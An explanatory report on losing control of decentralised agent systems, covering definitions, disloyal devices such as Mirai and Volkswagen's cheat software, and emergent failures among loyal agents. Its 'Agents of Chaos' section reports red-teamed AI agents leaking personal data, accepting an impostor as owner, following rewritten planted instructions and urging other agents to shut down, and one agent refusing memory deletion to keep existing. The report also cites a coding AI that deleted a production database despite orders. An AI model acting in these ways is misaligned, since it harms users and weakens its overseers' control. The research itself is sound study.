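# Can decentralised systems of autonomous agents get out of control?

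## What it means to lose control of many interacting agents

A decentralised system of autonomous agents is a set of devices or programs that affect one another while no central controller decides what the whole set does. An agent is anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them towards a goal without step-by-step instruction. This definition barely covers a thermostat, but it clearly covers self-driving cars and the AI agents that companies use to write software or answer customers. Such an AI agent consists of a large language model (a program trained on text) and software that runs it in a loop. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop as planning, acting with the available tools, observing the outcome, and repeating.

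An agent's principal is the person or organisation whose instructions and interests the agent should serve. For a car charger on a garage wall, the principal is the car's owner, though the manufacturer may want the charger to behave differently.

In a decentralised system, each agent acts on local information, such as the price on its own meter or the file it has just opened. Ant colonies and market economies also work this way, and mostly work well, so the lack of a controller is not in itself a sign of trouble. On a power grid, home chargers, water heaters and batteries time their power use according to a tariff, and they affect one another through the shared wires without needing to exchange messages. Trading programs, each buying and selling for a bank or a fund, interact through prices, because each order shifts the price to which the others react. AI agents that share a codebase, the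 files from which a company builds its software, interact through those files. One programmer's agent might rename a function and break the work of another programmer's agent. When Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026, few were deliberately connecting agents to one another, but agents working for different people could already affect one another through shared documents, calendars and code.

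Coupling is how quickly and strongly a change in one part of a system affects the others. Fast trading programs are tightly coupled, while agents that share a calendar are loosely coupled. In a tightly coupled system, one failure can trigger a second, which can trigger a third. This chain of failures is called a cascade.

A system can lack a central controller and still have a single owner. Reid and colleagues sort deployments by the rules that all the agents share. One organisation may govern every agent, several organisations may accept a shared framework, as on a marketplace, or the environment may be open, with no central authority. The agents in a company's codebase may coordinate without a central controller, but the company can still revoke all their passwords in an afternoon, whereas nobody has that kind of control over every charger in a country.

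### Predicting, steering and stopping

Controlling such a system means being able to predict what it will do, steer it towards something else, and stop it. Most definitions of loss of control mention at least one of these abilities. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) says that loss of control occurs when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), describes it as "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". We can combine these to define loss of control as a state in which the people responsible can no longer predict, steer or stop a system well enough to prevent outcomes they reject.

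People can lose the ability to predict, steer or stop a system of agents while keeping the other two. Nobody can forecast the next minute on a stock exchange, but the exchange can change its rules and halt trading, and people do not normally call a market out of control because its prices surprise them. After a power cut in winter, the grid operator knows that thousands of electric heaters in cold houses will come on together once the current returns, and can keep the district disconnected, but cannot make the heaters take turns. If a company uses agents to maintain its payment software, its managers may know quite well what the agents will do each day and be able to redirect them at will. They can also switch the agents off, but may have no staff left who could keep payments running for a week without them.

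Uuk and colleagues, following the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, reason that a system with some autonomy cannot be fully controlled, because people cannot reliably control actions that they cannot predict. If this standard were applied to each agent, every decentralised system of autonomous agents would be out of control from the start. But people usually need to control the system as a whole, which is different from controlling each agent. This can be easier, because the whole can be more predictable than its parts, as when a city's water use is steadier than any one household's. It can also be harder because, as Reid and colleagues point out, linked agents show behaviour that people cannot fully predict from any single agent's design.

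### Control as setting and reaching goals

A proposal from July 2026 starts from the person in control and leaves the controlled thing aside. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as being able to choose goals that are within reach but would not come about by themselves, and then to achieve them dependably. Nobody controls the sunrise, on this account, because it comes whatever anybody does. Being in control has four requirements:

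- People must be able to set goals, and to reset them when they fail.
- They need a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening.
- They need enough capacity to counter whatever disturbs the plan. A heater too weak for a blizzard lacks it, and so does a thermostat that takes one reading a year.
- The goals of the parts must fit well enough with the goals of the whole.

They illustrate control without command with a shepherd, who can use a dog to move the herd even though no single sheep is under direct control at every moment. Similarly, a delivery company gets parcels delivered by setting routes, schedules and bonuses, without driving the trucks itself.

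On this account, a party can have control without any of the three powers, or lack control despite having one of them. A householder can neither predict, steer nor stop the power grid, but still achieves the goal of lighting the kitchen every evening. A bank may be able to halt all its trading programs within a second and still fail to achieve its goal, because halting leaves it holding shares that lose value by the minute. Chin and colleagues conclude that control is always relative to who has it and at what level. This is useful for describing systems with thousands of principals, where one party may lose control while another still achieves its goals as usual.

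The drawback of the goal-based account is its breadth. The paper's examples of lost control include courts swamped with AI-generated fake evidence and a truck driver who has a heart attack, and it accepts that losses in this sense "have existed for a long time". Almost any failed plan with a mechanism behind it would count. The paper also leaves game-theoretic situations with many agents to further work. The three powers are a more precise way to ask whether a system can escape the people who build and use it, but they lack the goal-based account's way of saying whose rejected outcomes are at stake.

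### From a surprise to a lasting loss

*Signals in the Noise* (2026) quotes a policy practitioner who calls loss of control "poorly defined to date", and the paper treats it as a matter of degree. This report distinguishes three points on that scale. A surprise is behaviour that nobody foresaw but that people can still correct. An accident that ends by itself does harm while nobody manages to intervene, until, for example, the overloaded transformer trips and cuts power to the chargers, or the trading programs have nothing left to sell. In a lasting loss of control, the behaviour continues or keeps coming back, and nobody can end it without intolerable consequences.

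Stix and colleagues built the most detailed scale of this kind. They found 40 scenarios of lost control in 130 works and judged 12 concrete enough to compare. They placed these by severity (how many people suffer and how badly) and by persistence (how hard it is to keep the AI system from further unintended actions and to halt the process it has already set off). The scale has three bands. "Deviation" covers harm that people can contain fairly easily, "bounded" loss of control covers great damage that they can contain only with great difficulty, and "strict" loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, with human extinction as the example. The line between deviation and bounded loss lies at about 1.4 billion dollars of damage, a threshold taken from a United States risk assessment and adjusted for inflation.

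Stix and colleagues used a single estimate of economic damage for both severity and persistence because the two roughly coincide in their 12 scenarios. Every scenario therefore falls on one diagonal line, which cannot represent a crash that destroys fortunes but is over in half an hour, or a minor nuisance that nobody can ever switch off. This is a particular weakness for decentralised systems, because both outcomes are easy to imagine with many interacting agents, so duration needs its own measure.

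Official definitions differ mainly in how severe a failure must be to count as a loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reserves the term for AI systems outside anyone's control where regaining it is "extremely costly or impossible", and *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its whole emergency scheme on which of those two conditions applies. The European code's wording also covers much less severe cases. Stix and colleagues describe a coding AI that wiped a company's production database after being explicitly told to change nothing. This arguably counts as a loss of control under the European wording, but not under the stricter definition, because people regained control easily. The case also shows that damage can be permanent even when the loss of control is not, since deleted data may be unrecoverable after the program that deleted it has been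 safely switched off.

A lasting loss of control does not require an agent that resists. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement of research aims, covers accidental and intentional loss of control, involving one AI system or many, and includes cases in which people passively cede control.

### The replacement test

When a group of agents does harm, the fault may lie in the agents or in the way they interact. To tell which, we can imagine replacing every agent with one that perfectly serves its principal, leaving everything else the same, and ask whether the harm would still occur. If it would not, something was wrong with at least one agent, perhaps that it was a disloyal device, meaning an agent that serves someone or something other than its rightful principal. If the harm would still occur, it is an emergent failure.

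The formal basis comes from *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024), which studies games where each principal hands all decisions to one agent. It distinguishes problems of control, where an agent fails to act on its principal's preferences, from problems of cooperation, where the agents do badly together although each acts as its principal would like. Control has two measures, each with a maximum of 1. Alignment is how closely the agent's preferences match the principal's, and capability is how much of the attainable payoff the agent secures, given what the others do.

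Their example has two self-driving cars, each choosing between the autobahn, worth 6, and a beachfront road, worth 2. If both choose the same road, congestion costs each of them 3 on the autobahn or 2 on the beachfront. Suppose the passengers value the roads exactly as the cars do. The payoffs, with car 1 first, are then:

| | Car 2 takes the autobahn | Car 2 takes the beachfront |
|---|---|---|
| **Car 1 takes the autobahn** | 3, 3 | 6, 2 |
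| **Car 1 takes the beachfront** | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |

The autobahn gives each car a higher payoff whatever the other car does (3 against 2 if the other car takes it too, and 6 against 0 if it doesn't). Both cars therefore take it and the average payoff is 3, where splitting up would have given 4. Neither car has failed its passenger. The shortfall is small here, and one passenger would lose a little from the split, so calling the jam a harm means adding up gains and losses across people. But Sourbut and colleagues show that the gap between a game's only stable outcome and its best one can be arbitrarily large, even with just two agents who have two options each and are under perfect control.

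Three invented cases illustrate the test. In the first, a street has 200 car chargers, each drawing 7 kilowatts, behind a transformer that can carry 800 kilowatts. The owners have set their chargers to run at different hours of the night, but the manufacturer, which has a side deal with an energy seller, has programmed them to ignore those settings and all start at six in the evening. Together they draw 1,400 kilowatts, and the street loses power. If the chargers had followed their owners' settings, the load would have been spread over the night, so this is a case of disloyal devices.

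The same street can lose power even when every charger is honest. Each owner has asked for the cheapest possible charge and the tariff drops at one in the morning, so all 200 chargers start at one and cause another blackout. Any charger that followed its owner's wishes perfectly but saw only the tariff would have done the same. If a single charger had held back, the other 199 would still have drawn 1,393 kilowatts. This is an emergent failure, though someone on the street could not tell it apart from the first blackout.

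A loss of control can involve both a disloyal agent and harmful interaction among loyal ones. For example, one of fifty trading programs in a market secretly works for the firm that sold it, and places sham orders that push a share price down by 1 per cent. The other forty-nine have honest instructions to sell after a fall of that size, and each sale lowers the price further, until the share has lost 12 per cent. Replacing the rogue program with a loyal one would have prevented this crash, but not the same slide a week later, when a pension fund sells a large holding for ordinary reasons. Removing the rogue program makes such crashes rarer but no smaller, because most of the damage comes from the interaction. The test of whether loyal agents would have prevented the harm is therefore worth applying both to the particular event and to events of that kind.

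The replacements must have the same information and channels as the originals, because chargers that could see the transformer's load might well take turns. If a harm disappears on replacement, the original agents were not necessarily disloyal. Stix and colleagues separate malfunctions that stem from misalignment, where an AI system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend, from pure malfunctions, which would include the failures of a loyal but incompetent agent. Replacement also removes collusion, meaning cooperation among agents that their principals did not want and that comes at the expense of those principals or others, because perfectly loyal agents would not take part. Harm counts as emergent only if the principals did not ask for it, so the harm done by a drone that loyally helps a burglar is misuse.

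*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) and *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) both argue that individually aligned agents can produce bad collective results. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) describes how agents empty a shared energy reserve because each draws on it to meet its own present demand. Nobody can test the claim directly, because perfectly aligned agents don't exist. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) makes the same argument but concedes that none of the studies it cites established that the agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. The possibility has been proven in theory, but it is harder to determine empirically how much of the harm in real systems arises this way.

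### Four views of the danger

People mostly hold one of four views about the danger of such systems. The first is that the danger lies in disloyal devices. *Devices Too Smart for Our Own Good*, an article by the campaign group OpenMedia, describes printers, coffee makers and tractors with locked software as "inherently disloyal to us". The second is that loyal devices can fail together because of how they interact. The third is that people gradually lose the power to stop the system or do without it, even if every agent in it is corrigible, that is, willing to wait for human approval and to accept correction or being switched off. The fourth is that control mostly holds, and that what people call its loss is usually a surprise or an accident that somebody can end.

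## The view that the danger lies in disloyal devices

People who hold this view think a network gets out of control because some of its devices serve the wrong interests. In February 2016 the security expert Bruce Schneier warned about the internet of things, meaning everyday objects such as thermostats and cars that contain computers and connect to the internet, in *The Internet of Things Will Be the World's Biggest Robot*. He compared their sensors to eyes and ears, their motors and switches to hands and feet, and the software in between to a brain, and wrote that people were building "a world-sized robot" without realising it. He expected this robot to be mostly benign, but also to maximise profits for whoever controls its parts and to help totalitarian governments and criminals.

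In *De-camouflaging Chameleons*, the legal scholar Rónán Kennedy (2019) looks at individual objects. He defines a "chameleon device" as one that appears to do its advertised job while doing something for a third party without its owner's knowledge or consent. A device may be made this way, or police, spies or criminals may alter it after the sale. An outsider may not need to alter an AI agent to make it act like this, because a persuasive message can be enough.

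Much of the support for this view comes from the fact that whoever controls a device's software also controls whose commands it obeys, as Richardson noted in *Involuntary Ownership Transfer of IoT devices* (2021), an unfinished draft for the body that sets the internet's technical standards. If one company or one criminal can change the software in a million cameras in a million homes, that party can turn them all against their owners at once, even though the cameras look like a decentralised system.

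### Devices built to serve their makers

Volkswagen and its sister brands Audi and Porsche sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016, with software that cheated on emissions tests. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the software detected when a car was being tested and turned the full emissions controls on only then. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide as the law allowed. Kennedy puts the number of affected cars worldwide at 10.5 million or more.

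Standard tests could not expose the software because the cars behaved perfectly during them. An environmental organisation hired engineers at West Virginia University to test cars under more demanding conditions. The Volkswagens, unlike the BMWs, did not perform as published, and the engineers eventually worked out why. The cars had been on sale for about seven years when the EPA issued its first notice of violation in September 2015. Volkswagen later agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and to pay 4.3 billion dollars in criminal and civil penalties. In a passage that Kennedy quotes, Schneier imagined the same trick in voting machines, which would work perfectly except on election day, when they would shift a few per cent of the votes.

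The Volkswagen case is limited evidence about networks. The cars did not affect one another, so the total pollution was the sum of what each car emitted. They also did what Volkswagen had programmed them to do, so they had not escaped everybody's control, although drivers and regulators had lost control without noticing.

Other manufacturers use their power over a product openly. In *Regulation through "bricking"*, Natasha Tusikov (2019) studies cases in which a company deliberately impairs a device through its software after selling it. In 2014 the smart-home company Nest bought Revolv, whose hub let people program their lights, garage doors and thermostats. Two years later Nest announced that the service would end on 16 May 2016. One customer said that his garden lighting, his motion-activated security lights and a burglar deterrent he had built himself would stop working. Nest offered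 refunds, but customers could not keep a working hub.

Licence agreements make this kind of control possible. Under Nest's agreement, updates would install automatically, and customers who objected could stop using the product. In 2017 Sonos announced that its speakers might stop working if their owners declined a new privacy policy. Tusikov argues that such companies write the rules for a device, interpret them and enforce them remotely, which no seller of ordinary light switches could do. A hub that stops working is only a nuisance, but a company with the same power over every heat pump in a country could leave millions of people without heating.

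A manufacturer can also sell this power. In November 2026 Google and its partners dismantled a botnet, a group of devices that an outsider controls through hidden software. According to *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (Krebs, 2026), Google concluded that the Chinese manufacturer Videostrong had shipped more than 1.3 million television boxes with software that secretly rented out their owners' internet connections and committed advertising fraud. Videostrong also sold criminals access to the boxes.

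### Devices that attackers capture

The Mirai botnet of 2016 was made up of cameras, video recorders and routers whose manufacturers had not meant them to be disloyal, but had left them easy to break into. Mirai was a program that searched the internet for devices and tried to log in with a short list of factory-set usernames and passwords. Every device it captured joined the search. According to *Analyzing The Mirai IoT Botnet and Its Recent Variants* (2025), Mirai's creators ran a company that sold protection against the kind of attack Mirai carried out.

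*Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues) reconstructs the botnet's growth, mainly from records of infected devices' scans that reached a block of 4.7 million internet addresses. On 1 August 2016, 834 devices began scanning within the first minute. The number of infected devices at first doubled about every 75 minutes and reached 64,500 after 20 hours. It stayed between 200,000 and 300,000 in September and briefly reached 600,000 at the end of November.

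Mirai's operators used the devices to flood targets with so much traffic that ordinary users could not get through. In September they hit the website of Brian Krebs, the journalist who later reported on the television boxes, with 623 gigabits per second. An attack in October on Dyn, a company that helps browsers find the servers behind web addresses, made it hard for people to reach Amazon, Netflix, PayPal and Twitter. Antonakakis and colleagues think the attacker was probably aiming at gaming services and disrupted Dyn's other customers incidentally, in which case the person commanding the devices did not intend most of the damage.

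Mirai captured identical devices together because they had the same weaknesses. If a manufacturer ships 100,000 cameras with the same password, an attacker who learns it can open all of them, whereas with random passwords he would have to break into each camera separately. A large network is usually resilient partly because its members fail at different times and for different reasons, and a shared password removes that protection. Antonakakis and colleagues found that the design decisions and market shares of a few electronics companies strongly influenced which devices Mirai captured.

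More variety might not make such networks safer. Antonakakis and colleagues welcome a move towards fewer operating systems, because the existing mix of software makes devices hard to maintain. The captured devices already varied in most respects, but they had poor security in common.

After Mirai's source code appeared online on 30 September 2016, rival operators built their own versions. The researchers found 33 groups of command servers that shared no infrastructure with one another, and one of the newer groups carried out the attack on Dyn. By late February 2017 the number of infected devices had fallen to about 100,000, apparently in part because some network operators had acted against the infection.

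The method outlasted the individual attacks. In August 2026, *New Mirai-Based Linux Botnet 'Evooo1Bot' Turns Victims Into Proxies* (Poireault, 2026) reported a new botnet built on Mirai's framework. A month earlier, *Arelion says Aisuru drives one third of DDoS traffic* (Tarre, 2026) described a botnet of more than 500,000 captured devices that accounted for about a third of the attack traffic on one large internet carrier's network. Ten years of repeated captures come closer to a lasting loss of control than any single attack, although the internet has kept working throughout.

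### AI agents that strangers mislead

An outsider can redirect an AI agent without breaking into anything. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, gave six agents email accounts, access to a chat server, lasting memory and the ability to run commands on their own machines. Four ran on the language model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6, and all six belonged to two owners. Over two weeks in February 2026, twenty researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them misbehave. The paper describes eleven cases in which something went wrong or might have.

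The agents did most of what strangers asked, unless the request looked plainly harmful. After a researcher said that time was running out, one agent gave him a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to him. Another refused to reveal a Social Security number in an email, but disclosed it, along with bank details, when asked for the whole email. In a more serious case, a researcher posed as an agent's owner in a new conversation. The agent deleted the files holding its memory and instructions, and accepted the impostor as its administrator.

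Misplaced loyalty could also spread. One researcher persuaded an agent to follow rules in a document that he could edit later. When he added harmful instructions, the agent refused about half the time, but complied once he reworded the instructions. It removed people from the chat server and tried to persuade other agents to shut down. It also sent another agent a link to the document without being told to.

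Shapira and colleagues attribute these failures to the lack of a "stakeholder model", a reliable representation of whom an agent serves and what it owes to everyone else. Without one, the agents tended to satisfy whoever spoke most urgently, recently or forcefully. Better engineering may not fully solve this, because a language model receives its owner's instructions and a stranger's text as one stream of words.

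The researchers were searching for weaknesses and did not measure how often they occur. They gave the agents unusually wide powers and ignored the guidance for OpenClaw, the software that ran them, to keep untrusted people away from the agents' communication channels. The paper also describes five further attempts that failed, including one in which an agent recognised disguised malicious instructions and refused to pass them on. Owners still had a lot of influence over their agents. One agent had spent over an hour promising an angry researcher that it would leave the chat server, but dropped the plan as soon as its owner told it to stay.

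An AI agent might also acquire aims of its own instead of serving an outsider. This would be the hardest kind of disloyalty to correct, because neither a new password nor a clearer instruction would make the agent serve its principal again. *Agents of Chaos* contains only weak evidence of it. When the angry researcher demanded that the agent delete its entire memory file, the agent declined, saying it would "cease existing as a coherent agent". But it later deleted its memory for the impostor, whom it took for its owner, so it is unlikely to have had a firm aim of preserving itself. The six agents also seldom used their tools for acting on their own initiative, and kept asking their owners for detailed instructions.

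### Remedies that pull against each other

On this view, the remedy is to make every device answer to its rightful principal. To prevent capture, Antonakakis and colleagues recommend random factory passwords, network connections closed by default, and automatic updates. Better passwords would only be a first step, because they expect attackers to turn to software flaws once passwords improve.

Securing a device against strangers doesn't stop its manufacturer from programming it to cheat, so hidden agendas need a different remedy. Kennedy proposes labels that tell buyers how transparent a device is, licensing for software engineers, and a duty to publish the code of some devices or deposit it with a third party. Tusikov's criticism of disabled products suggests that owners need stronger rights. For AI agents, the equivalents are a dependable way to check who is giving an order, clear rules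 about whose orders take priority, and training that aligns each agent with its principal. Schneier doubted that the market would produce such remedies by itself, and called for a government Department of Technology Policy, probably with the authority to regulate.

Protecting a device against one kind of disloyalty can expose it to another. In late November 2016 a version of Mirai attacked home routers through the system that internet providers use to manage them remotely, and caused an outage at the German provider Deutsche Telekom. The company then used automatic updates to repair its routers quickly, with little effort from customers. Nest had relied on the same kind of remote access when it shut down the Revolv hubs. Cutting a device's connection to its manufacturer protects the owner from the manufacturer's decisions and from anyone who breaks into the manufacturer's systems, but it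 also stops the repairs.

### Loyal to whom?

Calling a device disloyal assumes that we know whom it should serve, but its maker, its owner, its user and the government may disagree. After Samsung's Galaxy Note 7 phones began catching fire in 2016, a recall brought back more than 90 per cent of them. Samsung then sent the remaining American phones an update that stopped them from charging. This overrode owners who wanted to keep their phones, but it protected them and the people around them. In another of Tusikov's cases, a Texas court ordered the satellite television company EchoStar to disable video recorders that its customers already owned, because a competitor had won a patent dispute. Saying that a device should serve its rightful principal does not settle such cases, because the parties disagree about who that is.

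Even Volkswagen's cars were not entirely disloyal to their owners. Kennedy suggests that the company may have limited the emissions controls on the road because the controls reduced fuel savings or engine power. If so, drivers benefited somewhat from the deception, while other people breathed the extra pollution. Some owners would have been horrified, but a car that was perfectly loyal to an owner who cared only about power would also have switched the controls off. Other people may therefore need protection from owners, which ownership rights don't provide.

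Richardson's draft works through the problem with an electronic lock on a front door. A landlord may enter to stop a water leak, and the police may enter with a warrant. If flatmates share a lease, none of them should be able to lock out the others. But when someone separates from an abusive spouse, the person who stays must be able to lock the other out. The lock receives the same command in both cases, and whether the command is legitimate depends on a legal fact outside the lock. A court could send the lock an order, but then an attacker who broke into the court's computers could open every door.

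An AI agent may also answer to the company that supplies its language model. When a researcher asked an agent running on Kimi K2.5 about the imprisonment of the Hong Kong publisher Jimmy Lai, its answer broke off with an "unknown error". Shapira and colleagues attribute this to restrictions at the model's Chinese provider, and point out that American providers also shape what their models will say. Such restrictions can be sensible, for instance when they stop an agent from helping its owner commit a crime, and an agent that obeyed its owner in everything would lack that safeguard.

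### When loyal agents serve rivals

Even if everyone agreed on the principal of every device, and every device served its principal perfectly, the principals could still want incompatible things. The captured devices in the Mirai botnets faithfully obeyed the criminals who controlled them, and this brought the devices into conflict with one another. Mirai removed competing malicious programs, including other versions of itself, from the devices it infected. Mirai devices also attacked 47 of the 484 command servers that Antonakakis and colleagues observed.

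Agents can cause harm while obeying principals who are neither criminals nor hostile to each other. Suppose two hospitals each tell their own purchasing agent to secure the last 1,000 doses of a drug, for up to 50 dollars a dose. The usual price is 10 dollars, but the agents bid it up to 50 within a few seconds. One hospital buys all the doses at five times the usual price and the other gets none, although each urgently needed only 500. Both agents followed their instructions, and no stranger misled them. Two human buyers might have made the same mistake, but more slowly, and one might have phoned the other.

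A defender of the view could reply that these agents were not really loyal. Each hospital would have preferred 500 doses at 10 dollars to a bidding war, so an agent that understood its hospital's interests would have proposed a split. This is a fair criticism of badly written instructions, but an agent that proposes a split reveals how much it needs the drug, and if the other agent keeps bidding, the first may get nothing. Whether cooperation serves a hospital therefore depends on what the other hospital's agent does and on whether the two can make a binding agreement, which aligning each agent with its own hospital does not provide.

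Schneier's essay allows for this problem. He thought the world-sized robot might be more like an organism without a single mind, with companies, governments and ordinary people controlling its parts. He expected its overall behaviour to be unpredictable because it would result from "millions of tiny goals and billions of interactions".

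## The view that loyal devices can fail together

People who hold this view think that a system of agents can do serious harm even when every agent does what its principal asked, so better passwords or more honest manufacturers would not prevent the harm. Five mechanisms can produce it: feedback that reinforces itself, many agents reacting alike at once, exhaustion of a shared resource, incentives that make each agent's best move bad for all, and tight coupling. Several of these often act together.

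### Feedback that reinforces itself

Feedback occurs when a system's output becomes part of its input. It can dampen a change, as when a thermostat switches off the heating once a room is warm, or amplify it.

In 2011 a researcher in the Berkeley biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory went to Amazon to buy *The Making of a Fly*, a specialist book from 1992. Used copies started at $35.54, but the cheaper of the two new copies cost $1,730,045.91. In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, Eisen (2011) describes how he worked out the sellers' pricing rules by tracking the prices. Once a day a seller named profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later bordeebook raised its price to 1.270589 times profnath's.

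Both rules make commercial sense. Profnath presumably had a copy and wanted to be the cheapest seller by a tiny margin. Eisen suspects that bordeebook had no copy and relied on its good customer ratings to attract buyers. If somebody ordered the book, bordeebook would have to buy it elsewhere first, so it needed a price well above its rival's.

Suppose bordeebook's price is P. Profnath moves to 0.9983 × P, and bordeebook then moves to 1.270589 × 0.9983 × P, which is about 1.268 × P. Each full round therefore raises the price by almost 27 per cent, and after n rounds it is P × 1.268ⁿ. The two rules give these prices, in millions of dollars:

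| Rounds since Eisen's first look | profnath | bordeebook |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.73 | 2.20 |
| 1 | 2.19 | 2.79 |
| 2 | 2.78 | 3.54 |
| 5 | 5.68 | 7.22 |
| 10 | 18.65 | 23.70 |

The calculation matches what Eisen saw, including the peak of $23,698,655.93. At this rate the price doubles about every three rounds. A book that started at $135 would pass $23 million after 51 rounds, which is less than two months at one round a day.

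Whenever the product of the factors is above 1, each round adds more dollars than the one before, and the price eventually passes any ceiling. The exact factors then affect only how fast it rises. If the product is below 1, the price shrinks towards zero. Given profnath's rule, any markup by bordeebook of more than about 0.17 per cent was enough to make the price rise without limit, although at a markup of 0.2 per cent it would have taken more than six years to double.

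Neither program malfunctioned. Against a rival with a fixed price of $100, profnath's program would have set its price at $99.83 and kept it there, and bordeebook's would have done the same at $127.06. An engineer who tested either program this way would have found nothing wrong, because the growth comes from multiplying the two factors, and each program contains only one.

The climb ended on 19 April, when profnath's price dropped to $106.23. The link that had driven both prices up soon brought bordeebook's down to $134.97. One seller could end the episode alone, and the only harm was a few lost sales.

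It is also an imperfect example of loyal agents. Both sellers presumably wanted to sell the book, and a program that fully served them would not have asked a million dollars for it. Eisen points out that the programs had no check on whether their prices were sane. They followed their instructions exactly, but the instructions served the sellers badly. A sceptic can therefore blame crude software that more capable agents will make obsolete. The other mechanisms are harder to dismiss this way.

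### Many agents reacting alike

Suppose a bank has 10,000 savers, each with an AI assistant that moves their savings when it finds a better offer. If each assistant has a 3 per cent chance of moving the savings on any day, independently of the others, about 300 savers leave per day. The number will hardly ever exceed 360, so the bank is safe if it has enough cash to pay out 500 savers a day.

Now suppose that all the assistants run on the same language model and read the same news, so that on 3 per cent of days they all decide to leave within a minute of each other. The average is still 300 departures a day, but there are 10,000 on one day in 33 and none on the other days. The bank runs out of cash the first time this happens, although every assistant has followed its instructions.

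*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, by Lewis Hammond and more than forty colleagues for the Cooperative AI Foundation, lists a run on deposits as a possible effect of assistants that constantly compare and switch products. Hammond and colleagues expect many agents to run on a small number of similar models, because few companies can afford to build the best ones. Thousands of agents with different names and owners could then respond to the same signal in the same way. This could cause trouble without an attacker, whereas shared passwords caused trouble in the Mirai case because someone exploited them.

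Smarter assistants would not necessarily help the bank, because an assistant that foresaw the run would have a good reason to withdraw its owner's money before the others did.

### Shared resources and bad incentives

Agents can also use up something they all need. Hammond and colleagues mention an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later. Suppose the town has 20 restaurants with 15 tables each, and 200 groups want to eat out. One reservation per group would seat everyone and leave 100 tables free. But if every assistant tries to reserve a table at every restaurant, the first 15 assistants take all 300 tables. Those 15 groups use only 15 tables, so 285 stand empty while the other 185 groups can't get a reservation.

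A cancellation fee would solve this, and the tables are available again the next evening. Overuse does more lasting harm to a resource that has to regrow. Hammond and colleagues describe GovSim, a test in which Piatti and colleagues had 15 language models share a fishing lake, a pasture and a limit on industrial pollution. The best model kept the resource from collapsing in only 54 per cent of cases. In related experiments, when one agent began to take too much, others often responded by taking more. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the 54 per cent is a poor guide to how current models would do.

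Agents sometimes exhaust a shared resource because none of them can see how much remains, and a public gauge may be enough to prevent this. Information does not help when the agents can see where they are heading and still have no better move. Take two pizzerias that each earn 100 euros a day and leave their advertising to agents. A campaign costs 30 euros a day and draws 50 euros of business from the other pizzeria, unless both advertise, in which case the campaigns cancel out. A pizzeria that advertises alone earns 120 euros a day, and its rival earns 50. If both advertise, each earns 70.

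Each agent does better by advertising, whether or not the other does (120 euros rather than 100 if the other doesn't advertise, 70 rather than 50 if it does). Both therefore advertise, and each owner ends up 30 euros poorer than if neither had. Here both owners would gain if neither of their loyal agents advertised, whereas in the earlier example of the two self-driving cars, one passenger had to lose a little for the average to improve. As with the two hospitals, cleverer agents would help only if they could make a binding agreement.

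In a 2025 essay for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Boulanin, Blanchard and Lopes da Silva imagine two states that use agents for cyberattack and cyberdefence. The attacking agent learns that bolder attacks give it more access, and the defending agent learns that striking back protects its network better than waiting. Without human oversight and rules to limit escalation, both states could slide into a conflict that neither ordered. The essay reports no actual case of this.

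### Tight coupling and normal accidents

Tight coupling determines how far a problem spreads before anybody can step in, though it doesn't cause the problem. Suppose a bread delivery reaches a sandwich factory 40 minutes late. If the factory has enough bread for three hours, production continues. With the same agents and the same delay, but only enough bread for ten minutes, the production line stops, the agent that books lorries cancels them, and the supermarkets' agents order replacements from a second factory, which may not have enough bread for the extra orders.

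Coupling is one half of the theory of normal accidents, which the sociologist Charles Perrow developed after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. *Accidents, Normal* starts from the premise that any part of a system can fail, including its design, equipment, procedures and operators. Engineers therefore add alarms, buffers and spare parts. In some systems, however, two or more small failures can interact in a way nobody anticipated, defeat the safeguards and confuse the operators. If the system is also tightly coupled, the trouble spreads before the operators understand it. Perrow calls such accidents "normal" because their possibility is built into the system, even if they are rare.

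The theory requires both properties:

- Complex interaction means that parts affect one another in unplanned and partly invisible ways, for example because they sit close together, share a connection or form feedback loops.
- Tight coupling means that processes cannot wait, steps have a fixed order, and there is little slack in supplies, equipment or staff.

A dam is tightly coupled, but its failures are easy to understand. A university is full of unexpected interactions, but it can find another lecturer or reverse a bad decision. A nuclear plant is both tightly coupled and full of unexpected interactions, and Perrow later suggested that global financial markets might be too.

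Four things went wrong at Three Mile Island. Three of them had happened before, and operators could easily have handled each of the four alone. Together they produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading. The operators followed their training, which made matters worse, and more than half of the reactor core melted. The whole core might have melted if someone who arrived about two hours into the accident had not seen what was wrong.

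Perrow's theory gives the view some support, but less than it may seem to. His accidents begin with small failures, whereas the view is that harm can arise when no part fails. The theory adds that the size of the harm may not depend on the size of the faults. Perrow also grants that normal accidents are much rarer than accidents in which one component fails. He doesn't count the Challenger, Bhopal, Chernobyl and Exxon Valdez disasters as normal accidents, because people had made large and avoidable mistakes in each.

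Perrow argued that tightly coupled systems need central control, because events move quickly and only the top of the organisation sees the whole. But when parts interact in complex ways, control needs to be local, because only people close to the equipment can make sense of an odd combination of small failures. He saw no clear way to have both without an expensive redesign. A network of autonomous agents has many local decision-makers but may have nobody who sees the whole.

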